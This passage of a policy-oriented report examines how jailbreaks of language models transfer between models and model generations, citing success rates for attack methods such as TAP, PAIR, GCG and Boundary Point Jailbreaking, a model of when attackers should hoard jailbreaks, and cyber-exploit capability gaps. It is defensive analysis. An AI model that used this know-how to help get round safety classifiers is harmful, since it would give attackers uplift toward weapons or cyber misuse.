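Optimising the attack on one model raised its success rate against all the others by 20 to 28 points. But the rates before optimisation were already between a third and three-fifths of their final values. Being related to the source model made little difference. The success rate rose less against Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same series as the source, than against Google's Gemma.

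Wu and colleagues' results complicate the claim that stronger attacks transfer better. They compared two search methods. One looked for attacks with a strong and stable effect on the source model, Qwen2.5-14B. The other favoured attacks near a tipping point, where a small change in the input alters the model's behaviour. In a matched test on the source model, the first method did better, at 64.5% against 58.0%, but the second did better on every other model, for example 25.5% against 16.1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Strength may predict transfer well across a varied collection of existing jailbreaks, as in Angell and colleagues' study, but poorly when choosing between ways of making new ones.

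*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower figure. It studies an attacker with no expertise who must choose among 70 known jailbreaks. A learning algorithm tries them on one model and increasingly selects those that work. In a preliminary test, the researchers applied the preferences it had learned on Llama-3.1-8B to xAI's Grok, where 21% of attempts succeeded. Success varied considerably with Grok's settings and the time of day.

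This 21% measures how well a preference for certain jailbreaks carries over, not how many of the attacks that broke Llama also broke Grok, so it isn't a transfer rate either. Some of the successes may not have needed a jailbreak, since the open models in the study answered about 44% of the harmful test requests without one. The preferences carried over much better between open models. Preferences learned on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 reached 87% on the 27-billion version, 2 points less than those learned directly on the larger model.

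A result on Grok is also weak evidence about other proprietary models. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safety organisation FAR.AI tested four proprietary models under identical conditions to measure the cost of reliably getting help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not manage to jailbreak Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

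One recent article, CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, suggests that jailbreaks transfer easily to the strongest systems. It introduces a September 2026 interview with Matt Fredrikson, head of the AI security company Gray Swan, and mentions jailbreaks from small open-weight models that "transferred straight to frontier systems". It names no models and gives no transfer rates. Fredrikson also co-wrote the 2023 paper on optimised strings, so the remark may refer to that work and not to current models.

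### From large models to small ones

Cai and colleagues studied transfer in the opposite direction. They made attacks on three large open models, including Llama-3-70B, and ran them on six small ones with 125 million to 1 billion parameters. Gibberish strings made with GCG transferred at rates of up to 88%, despite their poor record elsewhere. Attacks made with AutoDAN, which gradually rewrites readable prompts, reached 53% at most and usually stayed below 20%.

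The most likely explanation is that some of the small models had very little resistance to overcome. Rates were highest on OPT-125M and SmolLM-135M but much lower on SmolLM2-135M, which is the same size, so size alone does not explain them. Cai and colleagues compared the attacks with harmless prompts, which almost never produced unsafe answers. That comparison does not show how often the small models would have answered the same harmful requests if asked directly.

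The paper also defines the 88% in two ways. Its formula divides the attacks that work on both models by all requests, but an appendix describes the figure as a share of the attacks that worked on the large model. If the formula is right, the transfer rate as defined here would be at least 88%.

A successful attack on a model this small may also be useless to the attacker. In one of the paper's examples, OPT-125M responds to a request about automating hate speech with a rambling remark about a bot, which counts as unsafe but gives no usable help. This problem is separate from the jailbreak tax.

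Defenders can still use this kind of transfer. Cai and colleagues built a filter that sends each incoming prompt to a small model, collects 20 draft answers, and blocks the prompt if more than 15% of them look unsafe. The filter can therefore catch an attack that transfers only some of the time. It reduced the rate of missed attacks by an average of 32.4% compared with a classifier that reads only the prompt, and let through 98% of harmless prompts.

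### Why "jailbreaks transfer" is too general

In these studies, the attacks that transfer most widely are readable prompts that people already share, such as role-play scenarios. In Shukla and colleagues' tests, one well-known template raised the average success rate across 15 open models from about 44% to 73%. But the same template succeeded only 6% of the time on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, where a method that learned to choose among the other jailbreaks succeeded 49% of the time. Optimised strings transfer well to models with weak refusal training but badly to many with stronger training, although Wu and colleagues' newer attacks had some success on proprietary models. Image attacks have transferred least well, though the results in *Jailbreak Connectivity* may be a sign that this is changing.

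None of these studies measures a transfer rate between two current frontier models with all their safeguards running. Most used open models without the external classifiers that protect many hosted ones. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers current models and puts the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. But these raw success rates do not show how many of the attacks had worked on another model. A low rate per attempt is also not necessarily reassuring, because an attacker can keep trying.

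A policymaker who wants to rely on transfer needs to know which attack, target and safeguards are involved. Without those details, the assumption that jailbreaks transfer could be used to argue either that a flaw in one model is an emergency for all of them or that restricting one model is pointless because the rest are just as exposed.

The general claim about transfer settles little in the Fable 5 case. The workaround contained no optimised string that might tie it to one model, but the published accounts give no transfer rate for it. Anthropic's argument that other models could do the same tasks concerns whether those models can produce equivalent outputs, not whether the same workaround works on them.

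## How attacks carry over between older and newer models

Developers usually keep older models available after releasing a new one. An attacker who jailbreaks the newest model can therefore try the same attack on its predecessors immediately, and on its successors when they come out. The obstacles to reusing the attack on older models differ from those on newer ones.

An older model usually has weaker safeguards, so a jailbreak developed on a newer model has less to get past. The older model may answer the harmful request when asked directly. But it may also lack the capability to follow the attack. Anthropic describes reconstruction attacks, which break harmful material into harmless-looking pieces and have the model put them back together. A model that can't reassemble the pieces will seem to resist, even though no safeguard stopped the attack.

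A jailbreak from an older model will work on a newer one only if it gets past the developer's changes, which may include a patch for that jailbreak, new refusal training and extra classifiers. The newer model's greater capability can help the developer or the attacker. The model may recognise a trick that worked on its predecessor, or it may understand a request in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model can't read. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* raises this second possibility. It comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested more than 30 advanced AI systems since 2023.

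### Old jailbreaks on new models

The clearest case of a jailbreak still working after a new release involves DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) ran a jailbreak that had circulated on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2, unchanged, on the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro. V4-Pro refused every direct harmful request, but with the jailbreak it complied every time and kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. The attack took about 15 minutes of work. The researchers used DeepSeek's own hosted service, where the company could have added a filter for the jailbreak, which was already public.

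A broader test, published in September 2026, suggests that DeepSeek is an extreme case. A researcher ran one prompt template, written a year earlier and never released, on 23 models from seven developers. The test used 179 requests for help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. An answer counted as a success only if the judge, a language model, gave it the highest score. For four developers, the results can be arranged by release date. For models tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning, the table gives the success rate without it.

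| Developer | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 100% | Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5: 0% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick: about 100% | Muse Spark 1.1: 0% |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5: 99.4% | Kimi K3: about 20% |
| DeepSeek | Earlier versions: about 100% | V4 Pro: about 100% |

Google's models fell in between. Gemini 3.1 Pro still answered 26 of the 29 cyber requests without reasoning and 19 with it. The later Gemini 3.5 Flash resisted better but not completely.

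These are success rates on each target, not transfer rates. The researcher had begun reporting the template to developers in September 2025, so some of the zeros may reflect a fix for this particular template. The template seems to have made Opus 4.6 more likely to refuse. The model answered 15 of the 179 requests when asked directly, mostly on the grounds that the information was already public, but none when they came inside the template.

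The same results are weak evidence that jailbreaks also work on models older than the ones they were developed on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick were both several months old when the researcher wrote the template, and both failed almost completely to resist it. The evidence is weak because it isn't public which model the researcher developed the template on.

### Three Claude models under the same methods

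Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, compared three models that Anthropic released in succession: Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Software wrote fresh attacks for each model, so the study measures how exposed each one is to the same methods, not whether a given attack carries over. It used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and four families of attack:

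- TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), in which an attacker model writes several versions of a prompt and develops the most promising ones in response to the target's replies
- PAIR, in which the attacker model keeps rewriting a single prompt in response to refusals
- PAP, a single persuasive rewording with no feedback from the target
- h4rm3l, a set of fixed disguises such as encodings and stock role-play templates

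A fast automatic scorer picked out apparent successes, which five language models from different companies then judged. Franco counted a jailbreak only if at least four of the five rated the answer harmful. Only TAP and PAP ran in full on all three models, with 15,652 attempts on each.

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Success rate, PAP | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
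| Success rate, both together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Attempts that drew any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| TAP, attempts with a reply only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| PAP, attempts with a reply only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Fable 5 was the hardest model to break, and the newest model, Fable 5.1, was the easiest. Under TAP, most of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 came from empty replies. These may come from classifiers in Anthropic's service as well as from the model, and the study does not separate the two. An attacker gets nothing from an empty reply either way, but the figures suggest that Fable 5 was not much better than Opus 4.8 at handling these attacks when it did reply. Under PAP, the differences between models remain when empty replies are excluded, so Fable 5.1 does seem to be easier to persuade than Fable 5.

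It is uncertain how much easier Fable 5.1 is to break than Fable 5, because Franco attacked Fable 5.1 some months later and with a newer attacker model. Among TAP attempts that got a reply, the study's figures show a gap between the two models, 12.07% against 9.74%, although Franco says the gap disappears there and gives this as one reason for thinking these differences mattered little. Whether Opus 4.8 or Fable 5.1 is easier to break depends on the judging rule. If one vote out of five is enough, Opus 4.8 is slightly easier, at 10.39% against 9.91%. Fable 5 is the hardest to break under every rule.

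The models' weak points hardly overlapped. Across TAP and PAP, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 21.9% of the time for exploit development and 26.7% for phishing and ransomware, while both Fable models were at or near zero. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded most often for psychological manipulation, at 45.6%. Fable 5 was the most vulnerable of the three to misinformation requests, at 21.7%. A jailbreak that works on one of these models is therefore weak evidence that it will work on the others unless the request is of the same kind, and even then the older model may be safer.

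Fixed disguises succeeded in only 0.17% of 46,956 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% of the same number on Fable 5. They include some of the oldest and best-known jailbreak techniques, which Anthropic has had years to train against.

### How long a break takes

The UK AI Security Institute measures safeguards partly by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. For two leading models released six months apart, the time needed to get reliable help with biological misuse rose about 40-fold, from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. The attack used on the first model was already public, while the second model required a new one. The institute still found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

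The 40-fold rise comes from one pair of models in one heavily defended domain. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". Other figures in the talk vary about as widely with no change in release date. One model took about five hours to break for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different developers, some took 30 minutes and others five hours.

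Anthropic's classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons produced some of the best defensive results. The first generation cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, though participants in a public contest found one universal jailbreak. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that testers had spent more than 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts against the next generation, finding one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) specifies that no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give. An attack that got seven good answers could still be dangerous, but it would not count as universal.

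OpenAI's cyber safeguards did less well a few months later. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the cyber safeguards on the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The best one it found initially succeeded on 10.0% of a set of cyber tasks, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. Yet the UK institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours, and they seemed to leave the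 model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to fix each one before launch, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

Unlike ordinary attackers, the institute's testers could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and could see at once whether a classifier had flagged them. This may partly explain why FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, failed to break the same model. An attack that takes experts hours with this access could take an outsider weeks, or fail.

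The seven-hour figure for one model is for biology and the six-hour figure for a later model is for cyber, so the difference does not show a decline. No published series follows the same team, with the same access, through successive models in one domain.

### Why safeguards matter more than release date

Newer models are usually more capable, but the UK institute found only a weak link between capability and resistance to attacks. Using data from a public attack competition, it compared models' robustness with their scores on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions. The R² was 0.097, meaning that differences in GPQA scores accounted for just under 10% of the variation in robustness. GPQA is a crude measure of capability, and Davies points out that the trend was at least slightly positive. But such a weak trend can't explain a 40-fold difference in attack time, which the institute attributes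 mainly to how much work companies put into their defences.

A good reason to expect this is that a company has to build safeguards separately from a model's capabilities. It can concentrate them on one domain, as several have done with biology, or leave some of them off a cheaper model. The three models in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, for example, have different safeguards. Without its outer safeguards, the Sol model resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5 had. The added protection came largely from the surrounding system, including new classifiers that read the model's internal activations. OpenAI trains these classifiers separately for each model and used them for Sol and the mid-priced Terra, but not for Luna, the cheapest.

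Capability sometimes helps a model resist attacks. With reasoning switched on, Kimi K3 resisted the year-old template completely, and it identified the prompt as a jailbreak attempt in at least 86% of its reasoning records. But reasoning made the Gemini 2.5 models more harmful, because they used it to work out fuller answers. Whether a model uses its intelligence to spot an attack probably depends on whether its developer trained it to.

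In recent tests, jailbreak success rates also vary widely among models of about the same age. Gray Swan has tested 54 models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, which are dated one day apart in November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra gave help with biological weapons in 2.9% of jailbreak attempts, and Gemini 4 Neon did so in 6.2%. In Gray Swan's public contest that month, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

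Comparisons like these depend on which protections each model is tested with. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduced an index that combines how often models refuse harmful requests, including some that use common jailbreak techniques, with how often they answer harmless ones. The index tests proprietary models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, which is realistic because an attacker would encounter them in that form. A newer open model can therefore score below an older hosted one even if its refusal training is better.

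A hosted model's release date may not match the age of its safeguards. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated tests of the same models with 542 biology prompts. Between early October and early November 2026, most scores stayed flat, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. Providers can also tighten safeguards after release. The researcher with the year-old template found Grok 4 among the easiest models to break in autumn 2025, but Grok models were much harder to break in later tests.

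### Using a jailbreak now or saving it

Someone who finds a jailbreak can use it at once or keep it for a more capable model. Using it increases the risk that the developer will notice and fix it, while waiting gives the developer time to block it by other means. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* sets out a simple model of this choice. Let *h* be the jailbreak's half-life, the number of months after which it has a 50% chance of still working. Let *τ* be the number of months that AI capability takes to double. The model assumes that each doubling adds a fixed amount to what the jailbreak is worth, so that it is worth 1 today, 2 after one doubling and 3 after two. The expected value of waiting *Δ* months is then

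*U*(*Δ*) = 2^(−*Δ*/*h*) × (1 + *Δ*/*τ*)

The first factor is the chance that the jailbreak still works, and the second is what it is worth if it does. The value is highest at

*Δ** = *h*/ln 2 − *τ*

or at zero if this is negative. The essay takes 4.3 months as the doubling time, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. The best wait then depends on the half-life as follows:

| Half-life | Best wait | Chance it still works | Expected value compared with using it now |
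|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | None | 100% | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13.0 months | 47% | 1.9 |

An attacker gains by waiting if the jailbreak's half-life is longer than about three months. But the gain is small at a half-life of six months, and an attacker who needs money now or fears arrest might well ignore it. The result is also sensitive to how a jailbreak's value is assumed to grow with capability. If value doubled each time capability did, an attacker whose jailbreak had a half-life longer than 4.3 months would do best to wait indefinitely.

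The essay concludes that safeguards may look stronger than they are, because the best attackers are holding jailbreaks in reserve. It considers it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling them, but offers no direct evidence. The essay's model also treats using a jailbreak as a single event, whereas an attacker might use one quietly for months without losing it.

How long a jailbreak keeps working differs between developers. The UK institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol worked only until OpenAI fixed them, while the public jailbreak for DeepSeek-V3.2 also worked on a later model. A jailbreak that works on a downloaded model keeps working on it indefinitely. A jailbreak saved for a future Claude model is much less likely to work than one saved for a future DeepSeek model.

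Some jailbreaks also keep working because of how developers handle reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that only OpenAI and Anthropic had any concrete route for outsiders to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, excluded them from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and received only an automated reply. A bounty programme's confidentiality agreement may also prevent a researcher from warning other developers whose models have the same weakness. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 explicitly allows such warnings.

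Attackers keep what they learned from writing a jailbreak prompt even after that prompt is blocked. The idea behind a jailbreak may remain useful for years, even if its exact wording stops working within days. OpenAI notes that many of its outside testers build up knowledge and techniques from one release to the next.

### What a break on one generation implies for another

The UK institute's record already makes it likely that all the older models can be jailbroken, so a jailbreak of the newest model adds little evidence on that question. The same jailbreak will probably work on older models if it gets past a classifier that protects them too. If it exploits a habit that only the newest model has, such as Fable 5.1's openness to persuasion, the older ones may refuse.

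A jailbreak of an older model is a reason to test the newest one, and the test can take as little as 15 minutes. How likely the jailbreak is to work on the newer model depends mostly on the developer. It will usually fail in its original form if the company has added classifiers and trains against known attacks, though experts may find a new one within hours. An old jailbreak may work unchanged on models from companies that have done little to block such attacks.

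The older model was easier to jailbreak with cybersecurity requests, the kind behind the June 2026 order. In Franco's tests, these attacks succeeded 9.24% of the time on Opus 4.8, which stayed on sale throughout, and 0.28% of the time on Fable 5. Franco probably tested Fable 5 after its return in July, so the new classifier may account for part of the difference.

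## When a weaker model can produce the same harmful output

Anthropic's main defence of Fable 5 in June 2026 was that other models could also produce the outputs in Amazon's report. If so, restricting Fable 5 could not keep those outputs from anyone. The claim is plausible for the simple flaws in the report, but on harder tasks the strongest models are far more capable than the rest.

### Anthropic's test of other models

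On the night of the order, Anthropic said that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities "without requiring a bypass", and named GPT-5.5 as one model with that level of capability. On 30 June it published fuller results, which cover at least eight other models:

| Model | Found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 | Reproduced the one exploit demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes | Yes |
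| GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not stated | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not stated | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Not stated | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | Not stated | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Not stated | Yes |

Anthropic named the three models in the first column only as examples, so some of the others may have found the vulnerabilities too. Haiku 4.5 is by far the weakest of the Claude models listed.

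The other models found the flaws when asked directly, so this is a case of different models producing equivalent output, not of a jailbreak transferring between them. However, Anthropic did not specify whether any of them at first refused to write the exploit demonstration.

If the results are right, the outputs in Amazon's report gave an attacker no uplift over other available tools. But the results don't show what the same technique would produce on harder tasks. Anthropic described the vulnerabilities as relatively simple. Some were publicly known, so the flaws or their fixes may have been in the models' training data. If the researchers had asked Fable 5 to fix code with subtle, unknown flaws, it might have found some that the weaker models would miss.

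Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a strong interest in the result. It reviewed the report with Amazon and the government, but neither has published a replication. Anthropic says CAISI judged Fable 5's safeguards favourably, but that verdict did not cover this comparison. Moussouris, who thought she was the only outside expert to have read Amazon's paper, wrote for Luta Security that every capable model can do this kind of work. But she did not report rerunning the tests or say which model produced each of Amazon's results. Anthropic also did not publish how many attempts each model needed, how much help it had, or how many false alarms it raised.

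### Why easy tasks cannot tell models apart

Suppose two models both solve every easy task, but one solves 5% of hard tasks and the other 60%. Testing them on easy tasks would not reveal this difference, no matter how many were used. On ten hard tasks, the weaker model would usually solve one or none, while the stronger would solve about six.

A test that mixes easy and hard tasks can hide the difference almost as well. With 90 easy tasks and ten hard ones, the models would average 90.5% and 96%. Someone who saw only those scores might conclude that the models were nearly equal, although one is 12 times as likely to solve a hard task.

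Something similar happened with Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026. It solved more than 85% of the UK AI Security Institute's apprentice-level hacking tasks, but UC Today reported that GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did about as well. The institute also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the institute reports that Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

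Some commentators still argued that GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, explains that scores on many of the tests behind this view were close to the maximum, and that some tests had used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, including newer and harder ones, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capability and GPT-5.5 two or three months ahead. The estimate for Mythos Preview is rough, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

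### The gap on hard cyber tasks

The benchmark in *ExploitBench* (2026) shows most clearly how the gap grows with difficulty. Lee and Brumley tested nine models on 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. They gave the models the patch for each vulnerability and asked them to build working exploits. Each model had three runs per vulnerability and up to 300 turns per run, where a turn is one round of thinking plus one action. Software, not a human or a language model, checked how far each exploit got.

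V8 has a sandbox meant to confine an attacker who has corrupted part of its memory. An exploit that runs the attacker's own code has to get past the sandbox. For each of five of the models, the table gives the number of vulnerabilities, out of 41, on which the model reached each stage in at least one run.

| Stage | Haiku 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
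| Ran the flawed code | 40 | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 5 | 16 | 24 | 27 | 37 |
| Gained some control inside the sandbox | 0 | 0 | 12 | 13 | 35 |
| Gained some access outside the sandbox | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 21 |
| Ran its own code | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Average cost per run | $0.81 | $5.41 | $29.56 | $51.40 | $203.93 |

Haiku 4.5 looks equivalent to Mythos Preview on the first stage alone, which mostly requires reading the patch. At the last stage, Mythos Preview succeeded on 18 vulnerabilities and the others on none, although GPT-5.5 succeeded on one when it used OpenAI's own coding tool. Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were among the models that reproduced Amazon's exploit demonstration, so success on that task is little evidence that a model can do the hardest tasks.

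The comparison has some weaknesses. The public models ran through their developers' ordinary services, where safeguards may have lowered their scores. The models also had equal turns, but an attacker could buy about 250 runs of Haiku 4.5 for the price of one Mythos Preview run, and three runs are weak evidence of what 250 would achieve. But Lee and Brumley found that the weaker models often got stuck well before using up their turns, so longer runs would probably not have helped them much.

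Other benchmarks also show large gaps, though some are smaller. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on ExploitGym, a set of 898 vulnerabilities in widely used software. With two hours per task and some standard defences switched off, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15. Counting exploits of other flaws in the same software raises the totals to 226 and 36 and lowers the ratio from about ten to about six.

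The most relevant comparison for the June 2026 order is between Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, and Opus 4.8, which stayed on sale. On CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attacks, Epoch AI gives success rates of 36.7% for Mythos 5 and 16.6% for Opus 4.8. The order therefore withheld a real advantage on difficult attacks, even if it made no difference to the tasks in Amazon's report.

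The gap to open-weight models was also large that summer. The UK institute and CAISI tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, shortly before its planned open-weight release. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it never managed to run its own code on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the most capable models did so on 20 on average. In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. The leading US models averaged 28.5, and GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model in cyber tests, averaged 11. The testers had switched off the US models' outer safeguards, so these figures come closer than those in *ExploitBench* to comparing the most each model can do.

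Kimi K3 completed the network attack once in ten attempts. A model with a much lower average may still be good enough for an attacker who needs to break into only one of many badly defended networks.

Newer Claude models show a similar pattern. According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, the model improved at identifying vulnerabilities but was still substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. In a later system card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber tests.

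### Finding flaws and counting false alarms

Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model exploits flaws, whereas Amazon's report was mainly about finding them. Weaker models seem to be much closer to Mythos at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Epoch AI found no benchmark hard enough to measure flaw-finding in the strongest models, and the evidence from real software is mixed.

Companies with access to Mythos Preview reported many more serious vulnerabilities in spring 2026. In May the number across 21 organisations was 262% above its 2025 level. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, so extra spending may explain much of the rise. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer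 saw no sign that it worked better than the earlier tools.

Fort argues in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the surrounding system matters more than the model. His company, AISLE, gave small open models the code containing vulnerabilities that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. All eight models detected the main example, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, according to a passage quoted in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*. One of them had only 3.6 billion active parameters.

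AISLE had already done part of the search by isolating the code, which weakens this test. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* describes an attempt to find a vulnerability that Mythos had discovered with less help. No model found it at first. When the testers narrowed the search to the single function that contained the flaw, the models came closer, but none identified it reliably. To do that, they needed a precise description of how the vulnerability worked, which someone searching for unknown flaws would not have.

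False alarms are another problem. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* counted 18 correct detections out of 18 in AISLE's results, but also 12 false alarms out of 18. Suppose a program has 1,000 functions and one is flawed. A model that always flags the flawed function, but also flags two-thirds of the sound ones, would produce 667 warnings, 666 of them wrong. An attacker or defender would have to check hundreds of functions to find the real flaw.

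Frontier models raise false alarms too. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, got a false positive rate of roughly 30% when it searched its products with Mythos and two other models. The rate fell as the company adapted the models to its own code. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview is better at finding flaws probably mostly because it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better. This is partly because it can often confirm a suspected flaw by building a working exploit for it.

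This evidence makes Anthropic's June result more believable, because models differ least on tasks like finding simple flaws. It also means two models that find the same flaws may still save an attacker very different amounts of work.

### The jailbreak tax

Even if two models have the same ability, an attacker may not get equally good answers from both, because a jailbreak can make a model worse at the task. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss. It is hard to grade instructions for a harmful task, so they made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, mostly in biology and mathematics. They then jailbroke the models and checked the answers. If *B* is the model's accuracy before it learned to refuse, and *J* is the accuracy of the answers it gives when jailbroken, then

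jailbreak tax = (*B* − *J*) / *B*

The calculation leaves out questions the jailbroken model still refuses, so it measures the quality of the answers and not how often the jailbreak works.

The loss of accuracy varied widely between jailbreaks. PAIR, the prompt-rewriting attack, reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on school mathematics problems by up to 91%, from 93.9% to about 8%. Filling the prompt with examples of a compliant assistant reduced accuracy very little. Jailbreaks that got past refusals more often did not consistently produce better or worse answers. The 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 lost no less accuracy than the smaller versions.

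A year later, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that the jailbreak tax did fall as capability rose among newer models. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and tested the models on five sets of harmless biology and science questions. For each jailbreak they tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best score, as a determined attacker might. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, and Opus 4.6, set to think for as long as possible, lost 7.7%.

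Much of the difference comes from ciphers. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks encode the request, and the weaker models often failed to decode it. Jailbreaks without a cipher considerably reduced Haiku 4.5's accuracy but had little effect on most of the stronger models. This may also help explain why Nikolić and colleagues found no benefit from model size. Their most damaging attacks had another model rewrite the prompt, which can confuse or distort the question in ways that a more capable target can't repair.

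As a result, the gap between two models can be larger when both are jailbroken than when neither is. The table shows Opus 4.6's lead over Haiku 4.5 in three situations, in percentage points calculated from Zhu and colleagues' accuracy figures. The last column applies when the weaker model answers the request without a jailbreak.

| Benchmark | Neither model jailbroken | Both jailbroken | Only Opus 4.6 jailbroken |
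|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP Bio (knowledge relevant to bioweapons) | 7.7 | 32.7 | 5.6 |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 13.0 | 29.2 | 13.0 |
| VCT Text (practical virology) | 24.0 | 34.7 | 19.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 27.8 | 48.2 | 22.7 |
| CloningScenarios (planning DNA cloning) | 39.4 | 33.5 | 15.6 |

The gap between Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 grows on four of the five benchmarks when both models are jailbroken, and on WMDP Bio it more than quadruples. CloningScenarios is the exception because jailbreaks lower Opus 4.6's score there by almost 24 points, more than they lower Haiku 4.5's.

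Which column matters depends on whether the weaker model has to be jailbroken. If it does, ordinary benchmark scores may understate how much capability an attacker loses by switching to it. If it answers freely, the jailbreak lowers the performance of only the stronger model, and the attacker loses less than the scores suggest. Amazon's findings seem to fit the second case, since the other models found the flaws without being jailbroken. The jailbreak probably had little effect on Fable 5's performance anyway, because "fix this code" is a short, plain request with nothing to decode.

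Anthropic employees carried out the 2026 study, which covers only Claude models. Most of the 28 jailbreaks would not get past current classifiers. One exception, an automatically optimised prefix called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, evaded them in 92–100% of attempts on 25 harmful biology prompts. With this prefix, Opus 4.6 lost only 2% of its accuracy on harmless questions.

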